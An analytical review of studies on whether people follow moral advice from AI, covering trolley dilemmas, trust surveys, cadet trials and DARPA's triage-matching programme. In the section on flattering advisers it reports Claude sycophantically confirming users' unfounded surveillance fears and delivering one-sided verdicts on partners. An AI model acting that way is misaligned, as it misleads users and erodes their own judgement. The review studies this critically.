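The chatbot argued for a stricter view when people's initial ratings were below the midpoint, and their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. It argued for leniency when initial ratings were above the midpoint, and the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. The changes lasted, with averages of 4.7 and 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings in the control scenarios hardly changed. Judgements about how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed much less consistently.

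The design would have been more convincing if the direction of the chatbot's advice had been random. Extreme ratings are partly due to chance, and tend to be closer to the middle when the same person rates again. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so some of the movement might have happened anyway. The control ratings don't rule this out, because they averaged about 5.5, and falls in high ratings would cancel out rises in low ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation.

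They also infer that participants didn't notice the manipulation, because the participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is manipulating them and still like it.

The answers in these experiments had no real consequences. The trolley study paid $1.25 for about five minutes, and participants lost nothing by agreeing with a chatbot about an imaginary stranger on a bridge. Some may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to use the advice. It is unclear whether people would follow it as readily with a real patient in front of them, though a study with military cadets comes somewhat closer to an operator's position.

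*AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) summarises an experiment on dividing resources that measured conduct rather than opinion. One player could take any part of 10 units from another. In one version, an algorithm first set an amount, which the player could then lower. The algorithm's figure influenced what players asked for, and players who knew that the algorithm wouldn't restrain them asked for more. The researchers conclude that people exploit a machine's failures rather than correct them. The result is relevant to whether a human in charge will act as a safeguard, but the algorithm in the game made a move instead of giving advice, and the players had a selfish motive that the medic lacks.

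The models are also old: the trolley advice dates from 2022, and the 2026 paper by Landes and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Their age matters more for conversation than for fixed advice. In conversation, a newer model might be better at finding the argument that persuades a particular person. But if a bare recommendation works as well as an argued one, better arguments shouldn't add much to fixed advice. Newer models may also contradict themselves less often than ChatGPT did in 2022, although later models still often contradict themselves in consistency tests.

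### Advice as a way out of a dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl argue that people follow moral advice whether or not it comes with reasons because a dilemma is a burden. Each option seems wrong, so people readily accept any advice that relieves them of the dilemma. The 2025 version of their paper concludes that the dilemma itself, not the chatbot's ability to argue, explains the influence. *Justification optional* more cautiously suggests that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape".

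The escape explanation fits the finding that a bare recommendation is enough to change moral judgements, but so do several others. People may take a recommendation as a hint about what most others think, or may simply agree with the last thing they read. Evidence would favour the escape explanation only if these other explanations didn't predict it.

If people want relief, advice should matter most to those who find decisions hardest. Ikeda measured fear of invalidity, the tendency to struggle with decisions and reconsider them afterwards. People who scored higher were more likely to report that advice had changed their answer, while trust in AI made no detectable difference. Each extra point on the seven-point scale raised the odds of a reported change after AI advice by about 35%. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the trait accounted for very little of the variation between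 people. Ikeda also identified changes by asking participants what they would have answered without advice, which the 2023 study suggests they can't judge well.

Ostermaier told Jørgensen that he had "a hunch" that people are more susceptible to influence when they are more uncertain, and he regards the bridge as the tougher dilemma. The 2023 result is consistent with this, but Ikeda's contradicts it, since advice swayed the Japanese participants on the switch but not on the bridge. They may not have been uncertain about the bridge, as more than three-quarters of them rejected pushing the stranger. However, Americans usually reject it too, so this may not explain why the results differ.

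Other results suggest that a dilemma isn't necessary. Ikeda also asked people to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Most people chose the woman when they had no advice, yet a recommendation of the man moved a fair number of them towards him. That choice involves no conflict between two wrongs. Nor does the scenario about the manager, in which Teng and colleagues' participants only rated somebody else's conduct and had nothing to escape from. (Their chatbot was arguing hard, so ordinary persuasion may account for that result.)

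If any advice would do, the convicted criminal's should have worked as well as anyone's, but it had no effect. Absurd reasons also seem to weaken advice. Perhaps people want an excuse that they could defend to themselves, and "a criminal told me to" isn't one. If so, the machine's advice works better because it seems respectable even when people know where its judgements come from. This would explain the results from 2021, but the researchers didn't test it.

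A more direct test would give participants the same dilemma and the same random advice, but let half of them pass the decision to someone else. If advice appeals to people because it relieves them of a burden, those most eager for relief would pass the decision on, and the advice should have less influence on those who still decide for themselves. If its influence stayed the same, relief would seem a poor explanation.

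## What people say about machine moral advice and how they use it

In surveys, most people say they would rather get moral advice from a human than from a machine. Yet in experiments with randomly assigned advice, machines usually influenced moral judgements about as much as humans did. People may distrust machines but follow their advice anyway, or the surveys and experiments may be measuring different things.

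### Less trust for the same advice

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in total. The two largest each analysed responses from just over 1,000 people in the UK, who read a dilemma, gave their own view and then saw an adviser's recommendation with a short reason. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby before it gives them all away. The adviser either recommended smothering the baby for the greater good or rejected this because killing is wrong. The researchers told some participants that the adviser was a human expert and others that it was an AI, but gave both groups the same recommendations and reasons.

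Participants trusted the AI less than the human and were less willing to trust it on other issues. They also said they would put more blame on someone who followed its advice. The differences were fairly small, roughly 0.1 to 0.3, apparently in standard deviations. Even participants who agreed with the AI expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human. They seem to have seen a good recommendation from a machine as partly a fluke, which is reasonable, since rewording a question can easily change a model's advice.

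Participants also trusted utilitarian advisers less in the dilemmas about killing someone to save others. Opinion on these dilemmas was divided, with 42% of participants in one study favouring the killing, 46% opposing it and the rest unsure. Disagreement explains part of the distrust, but some remained after Myers and Everett adjusted for it. Other dilemmas involved a choice between helping many strangers and helping someone closer to home, such as giving to a malaria charity or paying towards a guide dog for a child at a son's school. In those dilemmas, adjusting for disagreement removed the gap in trust.

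The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a summary from the research project, states that people trust AI advisers less than human ones, particularly when the AI's advice is utilitarian. The two large studies don't show that such advice reduces trust in machines more than in humans, though the summary could suggest it. Human advisers also lost trust when their advice was utilitarian, and in one of the studies they lost more than AI advisers did for recommending a killing, once the researchers had adjusted for agreement. Participants were more surprised when an AI's advice wasn't utilitarian, so perhaps they held the recommendation to kill less against a machine because they expected it. If medics react the same way, they may be less suspicious of a tablet that recommends sacrificing one casualty to save several than of a colleague who does.

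These studies measured attitudes rather than reliance. Participants gave their own view before they saw the advice and didn't give it again afterwards, so the results can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Even the question about "willingness" was only about how far people would trust the adviser on other issues.

### Capable, less moral and followed about as often

Tolmeijer and colleagues measured both trust and behaviour in a simulation where 428 people played drone operators. Some chose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, and others chose where to shoot down a drone carrying a bomb towards a football stadium. Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and had 30 seconds for each.

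The choices involve a value question as well as arithmetic. In one example, the operator can send the masks to a place with an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 or a 48% chance of saving 92. On average, these options would save about 28, 44 and 44 people. An operator who wants to save as many people as possible on average would avoid the first place, but one who wants to be fairly sure of saving someone might choose it. Both experts recommended the option most likely to succeed in two decisions and the one with the best expected result in the other two.

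Participants rated the AI as more capable than the human expert (5.66 against 5.15 on average) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 against 5.00), and they trusted the AI slightly more overall. They could also mark an item such as "sincere" as not applicable. For the average moral item, about 121 participants did so for the AI and about 45 for the human, so the AI's moral rating leaves out many of the people who thought a machine couldn't be moral or immoral.

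Their lower moral trust didn't stop them following the AI:

| Decision | Followed the human expert | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 54% | 61% |
| 4 | 57% | 62% |

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that people accept an AI's advice more often than a human's. This is true only of the last two decisions, where the differences were statistically significant. Averaged over all four, participants followed the AI 54% of the time and the human 53%. (These figures also include people who would have made the same choice without advice, because nobody gave an answer before seeing the recommendation.)

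The display full of probabilities may have made participants think that capability was what mattered. If so, they trusted the AI for its skill with numbers on a question that numbers couldn't settle. The same could happen with a triage tablet that shows survival chances next to the advice "treat the sergeant".

### A chatbot and a newspaper ethicist

People view machine advice more favourably when they can read it, especially when they don't know a machine wrote it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example of style and had it answer the same dilemmas.

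In a pilot study, 187 people judged the replies without knowing who had written them. The sample included 69 business students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, the AI's replies scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants had to choose between the two replies, they chose the AI's 57% of the time. Most of this preference came from members of the public, who chose the AI's reply 60% of the time. The students and the experts were too evenly split to show a reliable preference.

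Participants rated usefulness, and no answer key shows whether either writer was right, so parity with a respected ethicist is not by itself a reason for trust. A reply can help readers think even if it weighs the considerations differently from how they would. Matching the style also removed many of the cues that people normally use to recognise a chatbot, which made the comparison fairer but less informative about how people react to chatbots in ordinary use.

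The main experiment randomly divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and chose whom they would rather ask, preferring a human expert to an AI such as ChatGPT 72.6% of the time. The second group read both replies, labelled by author, and picked Appiah's as more useful 53.2% of the time. The third group read the replies without labels and picked Appiah's 46.3% of the time.

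Meincke and colleagues conclude that people's aversion to machine advice shrinks once they see how good it is. That may be right, but the two groups also answered different questions. People who hadn't seen the replies said whom they would want advice from, while those who had seen them said which text would be more useful to the letter-writer. Someone could find ChatGPT's text more useful and still want to talk to a human about a family quarrel, so some of the 19-point drop could come from the wording. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled replies avoids this problem and suggests that disclosing the AI's authorship lowered support for its replies by about 7 points.

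### Agreement with the verdict and with the reasons

Whether people accept a machine's verdict also depends on what the verdict is. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three experiments with 804 participants. In one scenario, an AI system flags a loan manager who has rejected unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, it flags a judge who has ruled unusually often against corporations in pollution cases. Liberals would tend to welcome an investigation in the first case and conservatives in the second.

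Participants rated whether the person should be investigated, how much they trusted the AI's judgement and how fair they thought it was. All three ratings depended partly on whether the verdict suited the participant's politics. Participants' general attitudes to AI also affected their ratings.

The system's job in every scenario was to spot a statistical anomaly, and the researchers described it as reliable. A participant's beliefs about prejudice could justify wanting to investigate the loan manager and not the judge, but they are a much weaker reason to doubt that the judge's record is unusual. Trust that depends on the participant's politics is therefore misplaced in at least some of these cases, even though people disagree about what should happen to the judge. Similarly, a medic who cares about continuity of care might accept the tablet's recommendation to treat the sergeant and check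 the facts only when it recommends the private.

Agreement isn't all that people look for, however. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the most popular adviser shared participants' reasons but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40% of choices, a modest lead over the other two, which received roughly 30% each. But its recommendation was opposite only to the decision implied by participants' answers to a 21-item values questionnaire. A participant who ranked family above achievement might still have wanted the promotion, in which case the adviser recommended what they already wanted.

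Park and colleagues then asked whether participants would use any of the advisers for new tasks. People rejected all three in 12% of cases when the task was to consult an adviser, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. People seem to become more careful as a machine gains control, although in most cases they were still willing to let one of the advisers act. The tasks were hypothetical, so participants did not face the consequences of any message an adviser might send.

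### Moral judgements handed to a chatbot

Conversation logs show what people ask for when no researcher has chosen the question. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, led the study. To protect privacy, the researchers used Claude models to classify the conversations and summarise them in groups.

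Researchers looked for conversations in which a user hands moral judgements over to the AI, which could let its values override the user's own. They call this "value judgment distortion potential" and grade it from none to severe. A conversation scores "none" if the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. At the moderate level, the user treats the AI as an arbiter of right and wrong, for example by regularly asking it whether they are a good person. At the severe level, the user systematically hands over moral judgement, with statements such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

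This approach suits contested questions because the standard is the user's own values, so it doesn't require an agreed right answer. But those values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which a person's judgement could be distorted, without claiming that it had been. They also accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself.

Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 moderate or severe cases of people handing value judgements over to the chatbot. If those were all such cases in the sample, they made up about one conversation in 190. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 severe cases daily even at the low end of the range.

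The overall rate is low partly because people use Claude for so much else. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development. Fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. (The researchers give the rates by topic only for all three combined.)

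The rates are approximate. The classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. Labelling a mild case as moderate passes the test, even though it adds a case to the count.

In the flagged conversations, users most often wanted the AI to judge someone's character, usually someone in their own lives. The AI called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told users to leave them. Nearly all users had asked for the verdict, and few argued with it. These verdicts are risky even when users welcome them, because the AI has heard only one side. The user's account of a partner's cruelty may be wrong or leave something out, and the partner isn't there to correct it.

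The researchers found no case in the December sample where a user's value judgement had demonstrably been distorted. This is only weak evidence that no distortion happened, because they could detect it only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. If someone ended a relationship on a chatbot's advice and regretted it a year later, the data would not show it.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements. They did so much less often than average when there were signs that a value judgement had actually been distorted, which often included regret. People apparently like handing over a moral judgement at the time but dislike it if they come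 to think it went wrong.

The higher ratings don't prove that users were mistaken to be pleased. Someone in an abusive relationship, for example, may have needed a plain answer. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and ratings come only from people who chose to leave one. They also don't show whether the same users would have preferred a reply that helped them reach their own view. In the same data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't tell how much of the rise came from new versions of Claude and how much from a change in who leaves feedback.

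### Advisers that flatter

High ratings are a concern because developers use human ratings to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues note that this can encourage sycophancy, in which a model puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. When conversations risked distorting users' beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic approval, and outright invention was rare. For example, some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". The users then returned with more elaborate suspicions, and Claude confirmed those too.

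Most users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief went on expressing that belief and did not express regret. They also rated these conversations above average. So people failed to notice flattery even about matters of fact, where a friend or a doctor might have corrected them.

Flattery about values should be harder to notice than flattery about facts, because the adviser doesn't need to say anything false. Suppose a medic gives the tourniquet to the sergeant, then asks a chatbot whether that was right. The chatbot praises the medic's loyalty to a patient already under treatment. Another medic, in an identical case, gives it to the private, and the chatbot praises that medic for saving the most lives. Both replies are defensible. Each medic becomes more confident and believes that the chatbot shares their values, although it would have praised either choice. They would discover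 this only by comparing replies.

The evidence for this kind of flattery is less direct. Sharma and colleagues' figures on sycophancy concern beliefs. For value judgements, they recorded the type of verdict the AI gave, such as a judgement of character, but not how often it was the one the user wanted. However, their summaries describe Claude enthusiastically approving of users' plans to confront neighbours, relatives and business rivals. This fits the tendency of Google DeepMind's small model to side with whoever was telling the story.

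In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people who imagined asking a language model about dilemmas relevant to young adults. Respondents who found such systems more likeable or more intelligent also rated them as more moral, though not as more capable of acting independently. This is only a correlation, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may rate it highly on everything. But if likeability does raise moral trust, a chatbot could gain that trust by flattering users, without giving better advice.

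It is unclear whether ordinary training would correct the problem. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, software that predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues, with Claude's help, wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement or confirm a doubtful belief. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used a preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. This barely changed the share of replies that took over the user's judgement or confirmed the belief. The model was supposed to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so it might have been expected to reduce that share. However, users' own ratings would suggest a stronger preference for taking over or confirming than the model showed.

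### What explains the conflict, and what doesn't

Much of the conflict between what people say and what they do comes from differences in what researchers asked:

| Study | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myers and Everett | rated an adviser after one recommendation | trusted the human more |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | rated both experts after using them | human more moral, AI more capable |
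| Tolmeijer and colleagues | made decisions with advice in view | followed both about equally |
| Meincke and colleagues | chose whom to ask, before seeing any advice | 73% chose the human |
| Meincke and colleagues | chose the more useful of two labelled replies | 53% chose the human's |
| Meincke and colleagues | chose the more useful of two unlabelled replies | 46% chose the human's |

People most clearly prefer a human when they judge the adviser, and much less clearly when they judge a piece of advice. These attitudes are compatible, since a medic can think that a tablet has no moral sense and still find "treat the private, he gains more" convincing. The people who rated the useless AdviceAI badly but were still swayed by it seem to have held both attitudes.

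A preference for human advice also matters less when no human is available. Someone who ranks a chatbot below a friend or a priest might still ask the chatbot at two in the morning. Among Claude users who showed moderate or severe dependence on it, about a quarter appeared to have no working support from other people. They may not have the choice that surveys offer between a human expert and an AI.

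In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, the AI did about 7 points worse when the replies were labelled, while several of the randomised experiments found no detectable difference between advice from a machine and advice from a human. The effect of disclosure is probably small enough to explain this apparent conflict, since most of those randomised experiments were too small to rule out a 7-point difference.

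Myers and Everett found lower trust in the AI, while the drone operators trusted it slightly more overall. The drone task involved probabilities and a time limit, which may favour a machine, whereas few people want to delegate a decision about whether to smother a baby. The measures also differed. The drone operators' overall score included items about capability, while the UK participants answered a single question about trustworthiness. It is hard to tell which difference matters more without an experiment that varies the task and keeps the measure the same.

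It is also unclear how well people's reluctance to hand over control predicts what they do. Park and colleagues found that people were three times as likely to refuse an adviser that would act for them as one they would only consult. Tolmeijer and colleagues made a similar comparison between operators whose expert only recommended an option and operators whose expert made the decision unless they vetoed it. The two groups did not detectably differ in how far they trusted the expert or how often they went along with it.

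One likely reason is that the drone operators couldn't refuse to work with the expert and could only accept or reject each decision within 30 seconds. Operators in a hospital or an army unit are usually in the same position, because somebody else has already decided to install the system. Their willingness to use it in principle may therefore matter less than whether they reject particular recommendations.

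## Trials with military cadets and medics

Most people in the experiments so far were online volunteers who had just met their adviser. The military cadets and medics in other studies were closer to an operator's position, because the cadets had worked with their adviser for months and the medics make triage decisions in their jobs.

### Cadets with a robot or a human adviser

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, randomly assigned an adviser to each of 62 US military cadets taking a course in military strategy. For three months, 41 cadets worked with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human in a simulated command centre. Both kinds of adviser did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. Each cadet then considered an imaginary war and chose one of five ways to divide the deaths:

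| Option | Soldiers | Civilians | Deaths in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all die | all live | about 6 million |
| 2 | most die | most live | about 6 million |
| 3 | some die | some die | about 5 million |
| 4 | most live | most die | about 5 million |
| 5 | all live | all die | about 4 million |

The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths (option 5), and they chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths (option 1), and they chose a third time.

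After the advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice, and the median moved from option 2 to option 3. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, along with six cadets who had kept their original choice. All 34 moved towards saving civilians, and the median returned to option 2.

After the robot's advice, 20 of 41 cadets (49%) changed their judgement, as did 10 of 21 (48%) after the human's. Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as humans can. The groups are too small to establish that, because the experiment could have missed a difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction. The researchers planned a separate test of whether the two effects were equivalent, but they don't report the result.

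They also say that nearly half of the 30 cadets integrated the new advice and made a lasting change. Of the 30, 16 went back to their original choice and 14 ended somewhere else. But in the whole experiment only one cadet finished closer to sacrificing civilians than at the start, while 19 finished closer to protecting them. The advice to minimise total deaths therefore had almost no lasting effect. The changes the researchers call lasting were nearly always towards the advice the cadet had just read.

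It is also hard to tell how much of the change in the cadets' answers the advice caused. No group answered three times without advice, and some people change an answer because someone asks them again. Every cadet received the advice in the same order. The final recommendation agreed with what most cadets had favoured from the start, so they may have returned to their own values, followed the last thing they read, or taken the chance to undo a choice they disliked. Reversing the order for half of the cadets would have helped to separate these explanations. No cadets got advice from a robot they had just met, so the experiment can't show whether three months together made a difference, as Tossell and colleagues acknowledge.

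Some statistics differ between the text and the tables. For cadets with a human adviser, the text gives W = 0 for the first change, which is possible only if every cadet who changed their answer moved towards option 5. The table gives W = 3.5, which means at least one cadet moved the other way. Both versions are statistically significant (p = 0.006 and p = 0.012), so the main result holds.

The analysis of the cadets' written explanations is less secure. The researchers counted 11 cadets who mentioned trust in the adviser after the first recommendation and 6 after the second. They report this drop as significant (p = 0.008), but a drop of five people can't give a p-value much below 0.06 on the test they used.

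Statements that a cadet was simply deferring never exceeded 8% of the explanations. Some cadets rejected the robot's authority outright. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and a cadet with a human adviser wrote, "He's an idiot." Tossell and colleagues infer that cadets weren't obeying the advice unthinkingly and that it changed how they weighed the considerations. That may be right, but participants in the trolley experiments were poor at judging how advice had affected them, and a cadet could follow the robot and only then notice that fewer people would die.

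About half of the cadets didn't change their choice after the first recommendation, and many argued that soldiers, unlike civilians, had signed up for the risk. One cadet moved part of the way but stopped short of option 5, because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". The intermediate options made this kind of compromise visible, unlike a choice between pushing and not pushing a stranger.

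### How In the Moment matches software to a medic

The advisers gave every cadet the same advice, regardless of the cadet's values. DARPA's In the Moment programme instead tests whether people will trust software with hard decisions if it decides as they would. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines this trust as willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, which is closer to reliance than to an attitude. DARPA's call for proposals, *In The Moment*, divides the research into describing decision-makers, building algorithms aligned with them and evaluating the results.

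*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of the method. A medic might have to choose between treating three moderately wounded casualties and treating one severely wounded one.

The researchers begin by choosing attributes on which medics differ. Cohn and colleagues used two in their main experiments. A medic high in the first tries to save as many lives as possible, and a medic high in the second, quality of life, favours patients likely to recover good function. Hu and colleagues chose the attributes for their triage scenarios partly through interviews with triage experts.

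The researchers then build a profile of the medic from her choices. Suppose she answers ten questions of this kind and treats the larger group in eight of them. The researchers record the whole spread of her answers rather than a single number, because someone who usually tries to save the most lives won't do so in every case.

Developers then tune software to the profile. In Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a company working on the programme explains its method. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula picks the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's. In the invented case, the medic's targets are 0.8 for saving the most lives and 0.3 for quality of life:

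| Option | Rating for most lives | Rating for quality of life | Distance on lives alone | Distance on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the three | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Treat the one | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |

If the software counts only lives, it treats the three. If it counts both attributes equally, it treats the one. If quality of life counts half as much as lives, the distances become 0.35 and 0.45, and the software treats the three again. So even software matched to the medic contains a weighting she may never see. Kitware's newer algorithms predict how relevant each attribute is to the case, which leaves more of that weighting to the software.

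Researchers then calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely the software's pattern of choices matches the medic's. Cohn and colleagues base theirs on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)

Here p stands for the medic's proportions, q for the software's and m for the average of the two. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The medic's proportions are 0.8 for the larger group and 0.2 for the single casualty. If the software's are 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.014, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score of about 0.99. (Cohn and colleagues compare smooth curves, but the principle is the same.)

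Such scores can be misleading. Software with the opposite priorities, which treats the larger group in only two cases out of ten, would still score 0.72. The score also compares only how often the medic and the software make each choice, not the cases in which they make it. Software that treats the larger group in eight cases out of ten, as the medic does, would score a perfect 1.00 even if its two exceptions were different from hers and it disagreed with her in four of the ten cases.

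In the last step, the medic reviews decisions by several unnamed decision-makers, some closely matched to her and some not. She rates how much she trusts each one and whether she would delegate similar decisions to it. She isn't told whether each one is a person or a machine, which keeps her attitude to AI out of the ratings. But a medic in the field would know that the tablet's advice came from a machine, and in some experiments people thought less of advice when they knew this.

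### Whether people trust software that matches them

In Cohn and colleagues' first structured experiment, alignment scores did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The 32 participants included military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. The researchers thought that they had asked too few questions (about 12 per attribute) and that the scenarios were unclear. For the next experiment, they added injury scores based on each casualty's vital signs to make the trade-off easier to see. Closer alignment then predicted more trust and more willingness to delegate when the attribute was saving the most lives, but not reliably when it was quality of life.

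They then rescored the data from that experiment with a new method, which estimated each person's profile by comparing their answers with a larger group's answers to the same questions. With these scores, the match predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because they developed the new method after quality of life had performed badly. Researchers who try several ways of scoring the same data are more likely to find one that works by chance. A new experiment with the scoring fixed in advance would be much stronger evidence.

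The profiles themselves may be rough. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate one would take 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, but the later experiment used six. A medic who treats the larger group 80% of the time would do so in all six questions about 26% of the time, and in four or fewer about 34% of the time. The same medic could therefore appear strongly inclined to treat the larger group one day and almost undecided the next. Comparing her answers with those of more respondents helps, but doesn't replace the missing answers.

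The journal article *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (October 2025) also concerns triage decisions on which experts disagree, and its title gives the same conclusion.

In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test of alignment. They recruited 263 civilians with no medical training, who made triage decisions and then saw a fictitious decision-maker handle similar cases. In one pair of cases, both included a child who would have a better quality of life if treated, but the child's sex and injury differed. The decision-maker made either the same choice as the participant or the opposite one. Some participants saw explanations, some had to press a button to see them, and others got none.

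Participants who agreed with the decision-maker had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating (p = 0.02). If someone who disagreed had a 50% chance of giving a rating above a certain point, someone who agreed would have about a 65% chance. The relationship was still weak, with correlations of 0.15 in one sample and 0.22 in the other, so agreement accounted for roughly 2% to 5% of the variation in trust. The survey also asked participants whether the decision-maker's approach matched their own. If the trust ratings include those answers, they partly measure agreement itself.

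Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision-maker, but their main analysis doesn't support this. Compared with having no explanation, seeing one multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5 among people who disagreed and about 1.1 among people who agreed. That is the reverse of their conclusion, and the difference is small enough to be chance. (In the larger sample, the simple correlations lean slightly towards their conclusion, at 0.18 with explanations displayed and 0.12 without.)

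The result is more troubling because the participants lacked training. Their own choices were little evidence of good triage, yet they trusted a decision-maker more when it made the same choices. So people's trust can rise with agreement even when neither side has shown any skill.

### The British trials and the move to cybersecurity

*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes trials that used DARPA's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Participants first answered questions at a desk, and the researchers used the answers to profile each of them. Participants then worked through a mass-casualty event in virtual reality and reviewed the responses of a lead "medic", an AI that was either aligned or misaligned with their profile. The researchers asked whether they would delegate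 to this medic, and told them only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl's account gives no results.

The trials measured four attributes. Two of them, quality of life and quantity of life, resemble attributes that Cohn and colleagues used. Merit focus concerns questions such as whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first. Affiliation focus concerns whether a medic would favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable.

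Researchers can measure an attribute without endorsing it. They have good reason to find out whether medics favour people like themselves, an attribute called affiliation focus, because an unmeasured preference is difficult to correct. But software that matched a medic with this preference would repeat the favouritism, and the medic would probably trust it more for doing so. Medics are normally expected to treat casualties according to medical need, so a close match on affiliation focus might be a reason to reject the software.

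DARPA (2022) planned to move from small-unit triage to mass-casualty events in the programme's second phase. According to Kitware, that phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, where the competing aims include confidentiality, integrity and availability. If an intruder enters a hospital's network, shutting down the patient database keeps the records private but stops doctors from reading them. Experts who agree about what the intruder is doing could still disagree about whether to shut down the database.

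The second phase also aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which software acts without a person checking each decision. A medic with a tablet can refuse a particular recommendation, but someone who delegates a whole class of decisions has to decide beforehand whether to trust the software. An error in the alignment score could therefore affect every decision that follows.

Kitware reports that its matched software received higher trust ratings than baseline models in the first phase, but doesn't give the ratings. Its target for the second phase is an increase from 60% to 85%, which it describes in two ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the figures as people's preference for delegating to matched software over a baseline system. If people had to choose between the two, 50% would mean no preference, so 60% would be a modest lead. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can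 Trust* (2026) instead describes them as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. By that measure, the programme could meet its target even if people delegated just as readily to software that matched them badly.

### When a match is a good reason for trust

The experiments test whether people become willing to delegate to software when its values match their own. Even a clear positive result wouldn't show that they should delegate. The best argument for delegating is that nobody can show that one medic's priorities are correct on a contested question, so software can at least apply the priorities of the person responsible. The intensive-care doctor who compared her tired judgement with her rested judgement had this kind of reason to follow a program that matched her rested decisions.

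A match is also useful when the person can't make every decision herself. Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's decision-making principles could guide less experienced staff in treating larger groups of casualties more quickly. If one medic is responsible for 50 casualties, software that applies her priorities to the patients she can't reach may be better than leaving each helper to guess.

In the Moment combines two ideas about whom the software should match. DARPA's launch notice describes the aim as matching trusted human decision-makers, such as seasoned experts. The experiments by Cohn and colleagues measure how closely the software matches the person deciding whether to delegate. For a new medic, these two ideas can lead to different software. If the software matches the new medic, it reproduces that medic's own judgement, including any bad habits. If it matches an expert, the reason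 to trust it is the expert's skill, and its resemblance to the new medic hardly matters. Even then, the expert's record supports trust in how she assesses wounds, but is much weaker evidence that she is right about how much continuity of care should count.

Matching can also reproduce a person's factual mistakes as if they were values. Suppose a medic keeps passing over older casualties because she wrongly believes that they rarely survive a certain wound. Her choices look the same as those of someone who deliberately prefers younger patients, so software trained only on them learns to pass over older casualties too. Correcting her belief would change her choices, but the software would stay the same until someone tuned it again. Cohn and colleagues' injury scores help with this problem because everyone who answers a question sees the same estimate of each casualty's condition.

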